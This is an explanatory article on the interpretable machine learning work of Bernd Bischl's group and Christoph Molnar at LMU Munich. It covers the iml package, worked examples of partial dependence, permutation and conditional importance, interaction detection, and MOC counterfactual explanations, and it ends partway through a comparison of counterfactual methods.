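# Interpretable machine learning at LMU Munich: Bernd Bischl's group and Christoph Molnar

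## The group, the book and the software

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how predictive models turn inputs into predictions and how to describe this in terms people can follow. Statisticians in Bernd Bischl's group at LMU Munich (Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München) have worked on it since 2017. They mostly examine a model from the outside, by varying its inputs, recording how the outputs change and summarising the result. Christoph Molnar, who took his doctorate in the group, collected such methods in a free online book and programmed many of them in iml, a package for the statistical language R.

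Gauss and Legendre used linear regression at the start of the nineteenth century, and later statisticians usually kept a model simple in advance so that they could interpret its parts. Machine learning mostly dropped that restriction. Its algorithms tune flexible models for accuracy on new data, and the resulting models often predict well but are hard to interpret. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace this history in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey article with the same title as Molnar's book. They write that interpretable machine learning took off as a field around 2015, judging by Google searches and the number of papers that used the term.

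### The people

Bischl studied computer science, artificial intelligence and data science in Hamburg, Edinburgh and Dortmund. He has held the chair of Statistical Learning and Data Science at LMU Munich since May 2020 and is one of the four scientific directors on the *Board of Directors* of the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which LMU and the Technical University of Munich (TUM) run together. MCML dates from August 2018, is one of six national competence centers for AI in Germany, and has more than 40 research groups, according to TUM's *MCML* page. Bischl also leads the development of mlr, a family of R packages for training and testing models, and iml works with it.

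Giuseppe Casalicchio leads the chair's interpretability team. The team concentrates on model-agnostic methods, which work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs, and on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature such as age. Images and text are largely outside its scope. Several people on the membership list of LMU Munich's *Interpretable Machine Learning (IML) / Explainable AI (XAI)* page appear repeatedly on the papers. Susanne Dandl, a member from 2019 to 2024, worked on counterfactual explanations and an R package for them. Julia Herbinger (2020 to 2024) developed plots that describe a feature's effect separately in different regions of the data. König (2023) wrote his thesis from a causal perspective, with Bischl as one of two supervisors. Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher of machine learning now at LMU's chair of philosophy of science, has written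 with both König and Molnar on what scientists can learn from a fitted model.

Molnar had begun his book before he joined the group. He earned two degrees in statistics at LMU, worked as a data scientist, and then moved to clinical research, where he had a four-day week. In the *Preface by the Author* to an earlier edition, he recalls spending the free day on side projects and looking for a good overview of interpretable machine learning in 2017. He found only research papers and a few scattered blog posts. In October of that year he became a doctoral candidate at LMU. He left the post in May 2021, became a self-employed author in March 2022 and received his doctorate that July.

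### What there is to explain

A bank that wants to predict the risk that an applicant will fail to repay a loan might use a linear model in which the risk starts at 10% and rises by three percentage points for every extra thousand euros of credit. Anyone can read the effect of a larger loan from the formula. The bank could instead use a random forest, which averages the answers of 500 decision trees, each with dozens of yes-or-no splits. It could print out every split, but credit amount would appear in thousands of places, combined with age, income and other variables, so the bank couldn't find a single number for the effect of a larger loan. The forest is a black-box model here because its workings are too complex to read directly, even though none of them are secret.

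Even an accurate model needs to be inspected. Molnar's thesis, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), mentions a model in which asthma predicted a better outcome for pneumonia patients, and an image classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. An accuracy test can miss such errors when the test data contain the same quirk as the training data.

The bank's linear model has built-in interpretability because its structure is simple enough to read. For the random forest, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which an analyst computes after training without changing the model. The distinction isn't strict. A linear model with hundreds of features and complicated interaction terms is also hard to read, as Molnar and colleagues acknowledge, and specialists can get some information from a forest's tree structure. Post-hoc methods are also useful for readable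 models. A list of decision rules shows how the model reaches each prediction but doesn't state the average effect of age across all applicants. Some critics want readable models for all high-stakes decisions. Molnar partly agrees, and recommends starting a project with interpretable models and choosing a black box only if it predicts better by a relevant margin.

Model-agnostic methods are always post-hoc because they need a trained model to query. An analyst who uses them gives up looking inside the model, but can replace a random forest with a neural network and keep the same explanation tools, or compare the two models on the same scale. The coefficients of a logistic regression can't sensibly be compared with the splits of a decision tree, but an analyst can measure how much worse each model predicts without usable information on age.

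Explanations also differ in scope. The applicant whom the bank turned down wants a local explanation, about one prediction, while the bank's auditor wants a global one, about how the model behaves across applicants in general. Both kinds can describe either effects or importance. A feature effect has a direction and a size, such as how much the predicted risk rises when the loan grows from 2,000 to 10,000 euros. Feature importance is a score, without a direction, for how much the feature matters to the model's accuracy or to the variation in its predictions. For a single prediction the two are nearly the same, because a feature's local importance is often the size of its effect with the sign removed.

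### Four steps

Model-agnostic methods have different names and notations, but Molnar noticed that most of them follow the same procedure. In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) described this procedure method by method and named it SIPA after its four steps.

A made-up table of three loan applicants shows this. The last three columns give the risk that the bank's model predicts for each applicant when the analyst sets the loan to a given amount and changes nothing else.

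| Applicant | Age | Actual loan | Risk at €2,000 | Risk at €5,000 | Risk at €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | €2,000 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| B | 40 | €5,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 60 | €10,000 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Sampling means choosing the cases, here A, B and C. In the intervention step, the analyst sets the loan in every case to 2,000, then to 5,000, then to 10,000, which turns three rows into nine. In the prediction step, the model computes a risk for each row. Aggregation combines these predictions, here by averaging the three risks for each loan amount. The averages 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40 are three points on a partial dependence plot (PDP), which shows the average prediction as one feature is set to different values.

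If the analyst skips the averaging and draws one line per applicant, the lines are called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. These are local explanations, and they show differences between applicants that are lost in the average. Between the smallest and the largest loan, the risk rises by 45 percentage points for A but by only 10 for C.

Permutation feature importance (PFI), the rise in prediction error when one feature's values are shuffled, needs only a different intervention and a different aggregation. Suppose A and B repaid their loans (outcome 0) and C did not (outcome 1). With the actual loan amounts, the model predicts 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, so its errors are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.75, with an average of 0.38. The analyst then shuffles the loan column so that A gets 5,000, B gets 10,000 and C gets 2,000. The predictions become 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15, and the average error rises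 to 0.50. The importance of the loan amount is the difference, about 0.12. A real analysis would use far more cases and repeat the shuffling several times, because with three rows a different shuffle could give quite a different result.

Other methods fit the scheme with more or less effort. Shapley values divide one prediction among the features. The analyst averages over the features outside a chosen subset, repeats this for many subsets, and aggregates the differences into a weighted average. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is harder to fit. Its user perturbs the inputs around one applicant, gets the predictions, and fits a small readable model to them. Scholbeck and colleagues count this fitting as aggregation because it condenses data into a function. That stretches the word a good deal, and other computations could easily qualify on the same terms. The scheme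 is more useful for locating where two methods differ. Very often they differ in the intervention, which also causes many of the problems. For example, a 25-year-old with a 10,000-euro loan may be unlike anyone in the training data, and the model's prediction of 0.65 for such a person is then close to a guess.

### The book

Molnar wrote *Interpretable Machine Learning* because he had looked for an overview and not found one. The book, subtitled *A Guide for Making Black Box Models Explainable*, is mainly for practitioners, but also for students and researchers. Each chapter opens with an intuitive explanation that should make sense without mathematics, and the theory that follows assumes some university-level mathematics. The web version is free.

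The book first explains what interpretability is for, then covers readable models such as linear regression and decision trees. Two long parts on model-agnostic methods form the core. The local part covers ICE curves, LIME, counterfactual explanations (changed versions of a case for which the model would give the desired prediction), Shapley values, and SHAP, the popular family of methods built on Shapley values. The global part covers partial dependence, permutation importance and several related methods. A shorter part covers neural networks. Molnar deliberately left out the newest techniques. He writes in the *Introduction* that keeping up with everything in print "would be madness and simply impossible", and that he prefers established methods and basic concepts.

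For every method in the book, Molnar explains how it works, what its strengths and weaknesses are, and how to interpret its output. This is probably the book's most valuable feature, since software manuals rarely say much about when to distrust the software. His thesis is written in the same way. The pages on the PDP give the formula and then what Molnar calls the method's two big shortcomings: averaging can hide that a feature works differently for different cases, and the computation can involve impossible cases when features depend on each other.

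The third edition of Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* came out in March 2025 and has 364 pages. It adds chapters on two methods, ceteris paribus plots, which vary one feature of one case, and leave-one-feature-out importance, which measures how much worse a model does after retraining without the feature. Two more new chapters, on the goals of interpretability and on the methods as a whole, are part of a reorganised introduction. Molnar also examined the example datasets in more depth, including the correlations between their features, replaced a cancer dataset with one on penguins, and added boxes with tips and warnings. Much of the group's research in the years between editions also dealt with what goes wrong when features are correlated.

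### The iml package

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2018) presented the *iml* package in a two-page paper. Molnar designed and wrote the package, and his co-authors advised on its design and scope. R already had packages for many of the individual methods, but *iml* was meant to bring the methods together in one package with one syntax.

To do that, iml has to work with models from many different R packages. It uses the Predictor, an object that holds a fitted model together with a dataset and passes data to the model in a standard way. R-universe's *Introduction to iml* demonstrates it with a random forest of ten trees that predicts house values in Boston. The user trains the forest as usual and wraps it with a call to `Predictor$new()`. The user can then pass the same object to `FeatureImp` for permutation importance, to `FeatureEffect` for a partial dependence curve, or to `Shapley` to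 explain one house's predicted value, and none of these tools depends on the model being a random forest.

The four steps are visible in the code. Every method in iml inherits from a common parent class, and anyone adding a new method has to write its intervention and aggregation steps. The Predictor handles prediction. The user does the sampling by choosing which data to supply. This choice is easy to overlook, but the same model can produce a different curve or ranking on a different set of applicants.

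The original paper lists partial dependence, ICE curves, feature importance, interaction strength, Shapley values, LIME-style local surrogate models, and a global surrogate tree (a small decision tree that approximates the black-box model). The package later gained accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, an alternative to partial dependence for correlated features.

Development has since stopped or nearly stopped. Casalicchio, Molnar and Schratz (2025) released version 0.11.4 of *iml* in February 2025, with Casalicchio as maintainer in Molnar's place. A year later, *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), the paper on a newer importance package from Bischl's group, described iml as "no longer actively developed". In its comparison of packages, iml offers permutation importance for a single fitted model, without confidence intervals or hypothesis tests. iml remains a reasonable way to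 learn the basic methods, but anyone who needs to know how uncertain an importance score is will need another package.

### How far the work has spread

The book seems to be widely used, but exact figures are hard to find. Molnar, its author, writes that researchers have cited it thousands of times and that instructors use it in their classes, but he gives no exact count or date. Even an exact citation count would include both authors who applied a method from the book and authors who only needed a reference for the phrase "black box".

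RDocumentation, a catalogue of R packages, listed 6,948 monthly downloads for iml version 0.11.0, from May 2022 (RDocumentation, 2022), and 4,821 for version 0.11.2, from March 2024 (RDocumentation, 2024). The dates are those of the software versions. The catalogue doesn't date the download counts, so they don't establish a decline, but they do show that iml had thousands of downloads a month several years after its release. Some of those will have been automated installations on servers, and download counts can't show whether anyone read the resulting plots correctly.

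Other people's software is a somewhat better sign of uptake, because programmers have to choose to build on a package. On CRAN, the central archive of R packages, the page that Casalicchio and colleagues maintain lists two packages that require iml and nine that can optionally use it. One of the two is the LMU group's own package for counterfactual explanations, and at least one of the nine, mlr3summary, also comes from the group. Independent uptake on CRAN is therefore modest, though these counts exclude analysts who call iml in their own scripts.

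The University of Wisconsin–Madison lists the book, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, among its machine learning resources. The Munich group has also turned its material into an open lecture course, with contributors from LMU, Hannover, Tübingen and the research institute BIPS. The license lets any lecturer reuse the slides. On the course's *Team* page, the group asks lecturers who do so to get in touch, because hearing from them helps it keep the project alive.

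## Describing how a whole model behaves

Anyone with a fitted model can get an effect curve or an importance ranking from iml or a similar package in a few lines of code. The package will compute one for any model and dataset, without warning the user when the result is misleading. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020, revised 2021), by Molnar, König, Bischl and six others, collects common mistakes of this kind. It illustrates most of them with simulated data, for which the right answer is known, and suggests remedies. Some of the mistakes concern poorly fitted models, uncertainty, multiple testing and causal claims. The others correspond to steps in describing a whole model: stating the question, checking how the features depend on one another, choosing a method, computing the result, and looking for variation that the average hides.

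### State the question

The question "Which features matter most?" is too vague to determine which method to use. An analyst might want to know which features change the model's predictions, or which ones make them more accurate. The answers can be completely different for an overfitted model.

Molnar and colleagues demonstrated this with 20 features of pure noise. They drew the features and the target independently, so the best possible model would always have predicted the average target. They trained XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees one after another, on a small sample with default settings. The model overfitted, using features that happened to match the target in the training data. They scored the features with SHAP and PFI.

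SHAP builds on Shapley values, which have an exact formula. For a set S of features, let f(S) be the average prediction when the features in S keep the values of the case in question and all other features take values from the dataset. With p features in total, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j. In words, it is the average change in the prediction when the analyst reveals the value of j, taken over all the orders in which the analyst could reveal the features.

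In the made-up loan table, the model predicts a risk of 0.20 for applicant A, and its average prediction for the three applicants is about 0.22. Suppose that age and loan amount are the only features. If the analyst reveals A's loan of 2,000 euros first, the average falls from 0.22 to 0.15. If the analyst reveals A's age first, revealing the loan then lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.20. The mean of these two changes, about −0.13, is the Shapley value of the loan. The Shapley value of A's age is about +0.12, and apart from rounding, the two values add up to the difference between A's prediction and the average. To get a global importance score for a feature, the analyst repeats this for many cases and averages the absolute values of the feature's Shapley values.

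This calculation doesn't use the true outcomes, whereas PFI does because it measures prediction error. In the noise simulation, the SHAP scores showed which features the model was using, while PFI on test data rated all 20 as irrelevant because none helped to predict new cases. Both results are correct. An auditor who wants to know what the model bases its predictions on needs the SHAP scores, while a researcher who wants to know which features help to predict new cases needs PFI.

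Questions about accuracy often need to be more specific still. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers to predict a disease. The doctor would need a different importance score for each of three questions: whether a biomarker has any association with the disease, whether it adds anything once all the others are known, and whether a particular set of other biomarkers could replace it.

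### Check how the features depend on one another

When features depend on one another, changing one of them alone can create unrealistic cases, like the 25-year-old with a 10,000-euro loan. The lecture slides *Pitfalls and Best Practices*, from Bischl's chair (SLDS LMU), use the example of height and shoe size, where shuffling the shoe sizes produces very tall people with tiny feet. The model has to extrapolate beyond its training data for such cases. Extrapolation has no agreed definition, and estimating where the data are dense is often infeasible with many features, so in practice analysts check whether the features depend on one another.

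The usual check for dependence between features is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which only measures how well a straight line describes the relationship, so two features can have a correlation near zero and still depend strongly on each other. In one example from Molnar and colleagues, a test based on Pearson correlation did not detect the dependence between two features, while a test based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also picks up non-linear relationships, clearly did. They recommend scatter plots when there are few features, and at least one measure of non-linear dependence in addition to the correlation.

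Importance can also be measured for groups of features. Researchers used the PhoneStudy dataset, which has 1,821 features of people's smartphone use, to predict personality traits. They sorted these features into groups such as app usage and music consumption and measured the importance of each group. Shuffling a group as a block preserves the relationships within it but breaks its relationships with other groups, so the method works best when the relationships between groups are weak.

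Unrealistic cases can occur even when the features are independent. Many packages compute effect curves on a grid of equally spaced values. If most loans are below 20,000 euros and a few are above 200,000, much of the grid lies between those amounts, where there are no loans. Molnar and colleagues advise using quantiles or randomly chosen observed values instead.

### Choose a method

| Method | Question it answers |
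|---|---|
| Individual (ICE) curve | How does the prediction for this case change if only this feature changes? |
| Partial dependence plot (PDP) | What is the average prediction if every case gets the same value of this feature? |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | How does the prediction change, step by step, for cases that already have similar values? |
| Permutation feature importance (PFI) | How much worse does this model predict when the feature's values are scrambled? |
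| Conditional feature importance (CFI) | How much worse does it predict without the information that only this feature provides? |
| SHAP importance | How far does this feature move the predictions, right or wrong? |

The PDP is the simplest choice for feature effects when the features are nearly independent. But in the loan table, age and loan size increase together, so much of the curve's rise comes from the unrealistic 25-year-old.

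One obvious fix is to average only over real cases near each loan amount, which produces a marginal plot, or M-plot. In the table, this gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, so loan size appears to make hardly any difference. The older applicants have the larger loans, and their lower risk hides the effect of loan size, a problem statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

ALE plots, which Apley and Zhu introduced, deal with both problems by averaging changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. In SLDS LMU's *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot*, the analyst first divides the feature's range into intervals. For each case, the analyst then computes the prediction at the upper and lower ends of the case's interval. The difference is the local effect. The analyst averages the local effects within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its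 mean over the data is zero.

In the loan table, A and B fall in the interval from 2,000 to 5,000 euros, with local effects of 0.15 and 0.10, which average 0.125. Only C falls in the interval from 5,000 to 10,000, with a local effect of 0.05. The accumulated curve therefore takes the values 0, 0.125 and 0.175, or −0.10, 0.025 and 0.075 after centring. The total rise is 17.5 percentage points, compared with 25 for the PDP, because ALE never uses a prediction for the 25-year-old with a 10,000-euro loan. Critics have shown that ALE curves can look odd even for simple linear models with interactions.

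For importance, the formula for PFI is

PFIⱼ = E[ L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Here L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between outcome and prediction, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature, and X₋ⱼ is all the other features. CFI uses the same formula but draws the replacement values from the feature's distribution given the other features of the same case. In Burk and colleagues' example from the penguin data, their software drew a new weight of 4,298 grams for a 3,750-gram penguin from the island of Torgersen, based on the island, the bill length and everything else in the row. Shuffling could have given it the weight of any penguin in the dataset.

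### Compute it

Burk and colleagues wrote xplainfi to make conditional methods easier to use, because they knew of no other general R package that computes CFI for any type of model. It builds on mlr3, the current version of Bischl's mlr software. The user supplies a dataset, a model, a way of splitting the data and an error measure. CFI also requires a sampler, the procedure that generates the replacement values. One sampler assumes the features follow a joint normal distribution. It is fast but can't handle categorical features. Another uses a form of random forest and handles both numerical and categorical features, but takes longer. A third, knockoff sampling, generates artificial copies of the features and permits a hypothesis test.

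Their main example has four features and the formula y = 2x1 + x3 + noise. The feature x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect on y, and x4 is irrelevant. They trained a random forest and measured the rise in squared error on test data.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in the formula | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PFI | 6.67 | 0.152 | 1.82 | about 0 |
| CFI (knockoff sampling) | 3.06 | 0.004 | 1.87 | about 0 |

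The two methods' scores are almost the same for the independent features x3 and x4 but very different for x2. The forest had used x2 a little as a stand-in for x1, which did no harm as long as the two were correlated. Shuffling x2 creates cases with a high x1 and a low x2, for which the forest had hardly any training data, so its predictions get worse. With realistic replacement values, the error hardly changes. How much undeserved importance x2 gets also depends on the model. Its PFI is about 2% of x1's in the random forest, but was less than 0.1% when Burk and colleagues switched to XGBoost.

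The drop for x1 from 6.67 to 3.06 has a different cause, which is the correlation between x1 and x2. Suppose a model has learned the formula perfectly and each feature has variance 1. The squared difference between a shuffled x1 and the original is 2 on average. The coefficient of x1 is 2, and squaring it multiplies this by 4, so the PFI is 8. x2 accounts for 64% of the variance of x1, and CFI varies only the remaining 36%, so its score is 0.36 × 8 = 2.88. The forest isn't a perfect model, but its scores are reasonably close to these values.

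The same calculation shows why conditional scores do not fully solve the problem. If the correlation between x1 and x2 were 0.99 instead of 0.8, x1 would keep only about 2% of its variance given x2, and its CFI would be about 0.16. The score for x3 would still be 2. A reader of the ranking might conclude that x1 hardly matters, although its coefficient is twice that of x3. If a model uses two nearly identical features equally, both can score close to zero, and an analyst who removed both for that reason would lose the information they share. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) also argues that conditional permutation can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated features, and that it estimates the same quantity as removing a feature and retraining the model.

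PFI can also be wrong in the opposite direction, assigning importance to features unrelated to the target. Ewald and colleagues generated 10,000 cases in which x2 was almost an exact copy of x1 and neither was related to the target. Their linear model nevertheless contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. In the unshuffled data the two parts nearly cancel, so the term has little effect on the predictions, but shuffling x1 stops them from cancelling and the error rises. PFI therefore rated both features as relevant. The scores correctly showed that the model used both features, but anyone who read them as evidence about the target would have been misled.

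Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call importance methods with unrestricted shuffling flawed and propose three replacements, one of them based on ALE. Molnar and colleagues are less critical, treating the unconditional score as information about the model's mechanism and the conditional score as information about associations in the data. Their position seems more useful, because some questions are about unusual inputs. For example, shuffling the loan column is the right test for a bank that wants to know what its model would do if a software fault scrambled that column. The objection is much stronger when the bank wants to rank what matters among ordinary applicants. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for detecting when extrapolation has inflated a permutation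 score. In its simulations, the test flagged the correlated features but not the independent ones.

Conditional versions of other methods can have the reverse problem. Conditional SHAP draws the other features given the feature of interest, whereas CFI draws the feature of interest given the others. Conditional SHAP can therefore give a non-zero score to a feature that the model never uses, because that feature contains information about one the model does use. Readers cannot work out what a score means just from knowing that the method is called "conditional".

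### Look for what the average hides

Even with independent features and a suitable method, a global curve can be nearly flat for a feature that matters a great deal. Molnar and colleagues constructed such a case with three independent features between −1 and 1:

Y = 3X1 − 6X2 + 12X2 (the last term only if X3 is at least 0) + noise

When X3 is negative, the slope of X2 is −6. Otherwise it is −6 + 12 = +6. Each slope applies about half the time, so the two cancel in the average. The researchers fitted a random forest of 500 trees to 1,000 cases, and the PDP for X2 showed almost no influence. The PDP for X1 showed the expected upward slope.

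The individual curves show the problem. For X1 they all rise together, so the average describes them well. For X2 some rise and others fall, and hardly any resemble the flat average. When curves start at different heights, shifting them to a common level or plotting their slopes leaves only the differences in shape. The curves don't show which feature is responsible for these differences, so the researchers used a PDP of two features at once, which showed that the effect of X2 depends on X3.

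Another warning sign is a flat PDP for a feature with a high importance score. Such a feature almost certainly has effects that cancel out in the average curve. PFI includes a feature's interactions, so for a model that had learned the formula perfectly, the PFI based on squared error would be 24 for X2 and 6 for X1.

Searching through pairs of features by hand is slow, and Bischl's group has developed methods that do it automatically. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues introduced one called GADGET in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023; journal version 2024). It divides the data into regions in which the individual curves are as similar as possible. It first centres each curve, so that differences in height don't count. Then it tries every possible split on every candidate feature, adds up the squared distances between the curves and their average on each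 side, and keeps the split with the smallest total. It can repeat this within each region. An earlier method from the group, REPID, is the special case of GADGET that uses PDPs and a single feature of interest.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on 500 simulated cases in which the slope of X1 was +3 or −3 depending on the sign of X3. They trained a small neural network, and GADGET split the data at X3 = −0.003, almost exactly at the true boundary of 0. This one split removed 98.6% of the variation among the curves for X1. It replaces a single flat line with one rising and one falling line, each with a simple description of the cases it covers. On a bike rental dataset, separate curves for working days and other days show two daily patterns that the overall average mixes together.

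Splitting doesn't solve the problem of dependent features. When the researchers made X1 and X3 strongly correlated, the individual curves again extended into areas without data. GADGET also works with ALE, and that version stayed close to the data and found approximately the right split. With SHAP values, the slopes in each region were only half as steep, because Shapley values divide an interaction's effect among the features involved. The user also has to decide when to stop splitting, because more splits make the curves within each region more alike, but twenty regions with their own plots are hardly easier to understand than the original model.

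In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further by looking for regions in which different explanation methods agree. One example is the model 3X1X2 + X3 + 2X4, where X2 is either −1 or 1. Across all cases, a method that ignores interactions gives X1 an effect of zero, while one that counts them in full gives 3X1X2. Among cases with X2 = 1, both give 3X1. Splitting on X3 likewise removes a disagreement about X4, which depends on X3 in the data. The choice of method matters much less within such regions, though agreement doesn't make the model more accurate.

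Regions describe an effect poorly when it changes gradually, for example when the influence of the time of day on electricity use shifts a little with every degree of temperature. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits smooth curves to the local effects from ALE, one for each feature that might interact with the feature of interest. The paper applies this method to an XGBoost model of electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco. The model predicted higher consumption when sunlight and temperature were both low, which fits the demand for heating and lighting, and when both were high, which fits the demand for cooling. SAILS handles only two features at a time and so far only numerical targets. In the group's simulations, it could still detect interactions when features were strongly correlated, but it showed their shape less reliably.

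## Explaining one decision with counterfactuals

Someone whom the bank has turned down will want to know what would have led it to approve the loan. Suppose applicant A, the 25-year-old from the loan table, asks for 10,000 euros, and the bank rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 0.40. The model predicts 0.65, so the bank refuses the loan. For a loan of 5,000 euros, the model would have predicted 0.35. "If you had asked for 5,000 euros, the bank would have approved the loan" is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced the idea to machine learning in 2017.

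A refusal usually has many counterfactuals. If age and loan amount are the only features, A would also have got the 10,000 euros at age 60, because the model would then predict 0.25, as it does for applicant C. This is true of the model, but A can't act on it. A method for generating counterfactuals therefore needs criteria for choosing among them.

### Four objectives

*Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) proposed four criteria and a search method, MOC, that uses all four at once. In the formulas, x is the applicant's case, x′ is the changed version, p is the number of features and T is the range of predictions the applicant wants. Smaller values are better.

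| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Desired prediction | o₁ = 0 if f(x′) lies in T, otherwise the gap between f(x′) and the nearest value in T |
| Closeness to the applicant | o₂ = (1/p) Σ δ(x′ⱼ, xⱼ), summed over all features j |
| Few changes | o₃ = number of features for which x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ |
| Nearness to real data | o₄ = Σ wᵢ × (distance from x′ to the i-th nearest real case), summed over the k nearest cases |

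The second objective is the Gower distance, which can handle numerical and categorical features together. For a numerical feature, δ is the size of the change divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, δ is 1 if the category changes and 0 if it doesn't. Changing a category adds as much to the distance as moving a number from its minimum to its maximum, so most numerical changes add less. The fourth objective uses the same distance, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. By default, MOC uses only the nearest case.

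The objectives conflict. A small change to the applicant's case usually changes the prediction only a little, and the most similar application that gets the loan may not resemble any real customer's. Most earlier methods combined their objectives in a weighted sum, so someone has to choose the weights before seeing any of the options. It is not obvious how to weigh a percentage point of predicted risk against one more changed feature, and different weights could produce a different counterfactual.

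MOC avoids the choice by keeping every candidate that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. The user gets the whole set and can weigh the trade-offs afterwards. A set is also more likely than a single counterfactual to include a change the person can make. If quite different counterfactuals all change the same feature, the user has some reason to think this feature matters for the decision.

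The 2020 paper illustrates this with a 48-year-old patient for whom a logistic regression predicted an 89% probability of diabetes. Recourse, a competing method for linear models, returned three counterfactuals, all of which made the patient about 20 years younger. MOC's were more varied. One changed only plasma glucose, and another only glucose and body mass index. But two of the six printed in the paper lowered glucose from 120 to about 3, far too low to sustain life. The dataset records some missing measurements as zero, which may be why the search treated such values as realistic.

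### The search

MOC searches for the set with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. The R package *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025) contains MOC and two other methods. With the package's default settings, the search runs as follows.

1. MOC creates 20 changed versions of the applicant's case by giving some features random values from the range in the data. It is more likely to change features that have a strong influence on this applicant's prediction, which it judges by how much the applicant's ICE curve varies.
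2. It selects candidates for recombination with a probability of 71% and mixes the feature values of pairs, so that a new candidate might take its loan amount from one parent and its loan duration from the other.
3. It mutates candidates, adding random noise to numbers and drawing new categories. An optional setting draws each new value from a distribution that depends on the candidate's other features. This gives more realistic candidates, but it is slow, so the package leaves it off.
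4. It resets each feature to the applicant's own value with a probability of 40%. Without this step, the candidates would gradually come to differ from the applicant in every feature.
5. It pools the old and new candidates and sorts them into fronts. The first front contains those that no candidate dominates, the second those that only members of the first front dominate, and so on. The next generation takes its 20 members from the best fronts.
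6. If only part of a front fits, MOC prefers candidates that are unlike their neighbours, both in their objective values and in their features.

The user can fix features that a person cannot change, such as country of birth, and limit the range of others. The user can also have MOC move candidates that miss the target to the back of the sorting. The search ends after 175 generations, or earlier if the user sets it to stop when the hypervolume no longer grows. The hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible objective values the candidates dominate, so a larger value means a better set. MOC then returns every undominated candidate from all generations.

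### A worked example

In the package paper, Dandl and colleagues applied MOC to German credit data on 1,000 bank customers, with seven features including the loan's amount, duration and purpose. They trained a random forest on all customers but one and treated that one as a new applicant. The loan amount was 12,680, and the forest predicted a 38.2% chance that the applicant was a good risk. They then searched for changes that would raise this prediction to at least 60% while keeping the applicant's age and length of employment fixed. The package accesses the forest through iml's Predictor object.

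MOC returned 53 candidates, but only 22 reached the 60% target. The others can remain because a small change that falls just short of the target isn't dominated by a larger one that reaches it. The package has a function that removes them. The first three candidates all reach the target and change only the loan amount.

| New loan | Reduction | Predicted chance of good risk | Distance to applicant | Distance to nearest real case |
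|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,460 | 5,220 | 67.8% | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| 7,054 | 5,626 | 68.2% | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| 6,435 | 6,245 | 70.4% | 0.049 | 0.034 |

In the first row, six of the seven features stay the same and add nothing to the Gower distance. The loan amounts in the data span 18,174, a figure that follows from the distances in all three rows. The reduction of 5,220 is therefore 0.287 of the range, and dividing by seven features gives a distance of 0.041.

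None of the three dominates another, because a larger reduction moves the counterfactual further from the applicant's data but closer to a real customer's. The higher prediction in the last row is not an advantage, since o₁ is zero anywhere in the target range. All 22 valid counterfactuals lowered the loan amount. Some also shortened or lengthened the loan, and one also changed the loan's purpose to a new car, changed the housing to rented and increased the number of credits. An applicant would learn little from that last counterfactual, but the reduction in loan amount shared by all 22 is informative.

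### How MOC compares with other methods

In the 2020 benchmark, Dandl and colleagues used ten datasets and up to five types of model on each: logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost, a support vector machine and a small neural network. They picked ten cases per dataset and used each method to look for counterfactuals that would reverse the prediction. They allowed at most ten counterfactuals per method for each case, which handicapped MOC because it can return hundreds. Their main measure was the share of a competing method's counterfactuals that were dominated by at least one of MOC's.

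MOC dominated all the counterfactuals from DiCE, which works with neural networks and logistic regressions, on all ten datasets. The researchers could run Recourse on six datasets, where MOC dominated 100%, 92%, 66%, 50%, 45% and 31% of Recourse's counterfactuals. Recourse often stayed closer to the original case but did worse on other objectives. For Tweaking, a method for random forests, the share MOC dominated ranged from 20% to 100%, in some cases based on only two or three counterfactuals.

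The 2025 benchmark compared the three methods in the package on six datasets, again with five types of model and ten cases per dataset. WhatIf returns the real cases nearest to the applicant that have the desired prediction. NICE starts from the nearest such case that the model classified correctly and copies its values into the applicant's row one feature at a time. At each step it keeps the change that scores best on a criterion the user chose. Dandl and colleagues extended both methods to return several counterfactuals.

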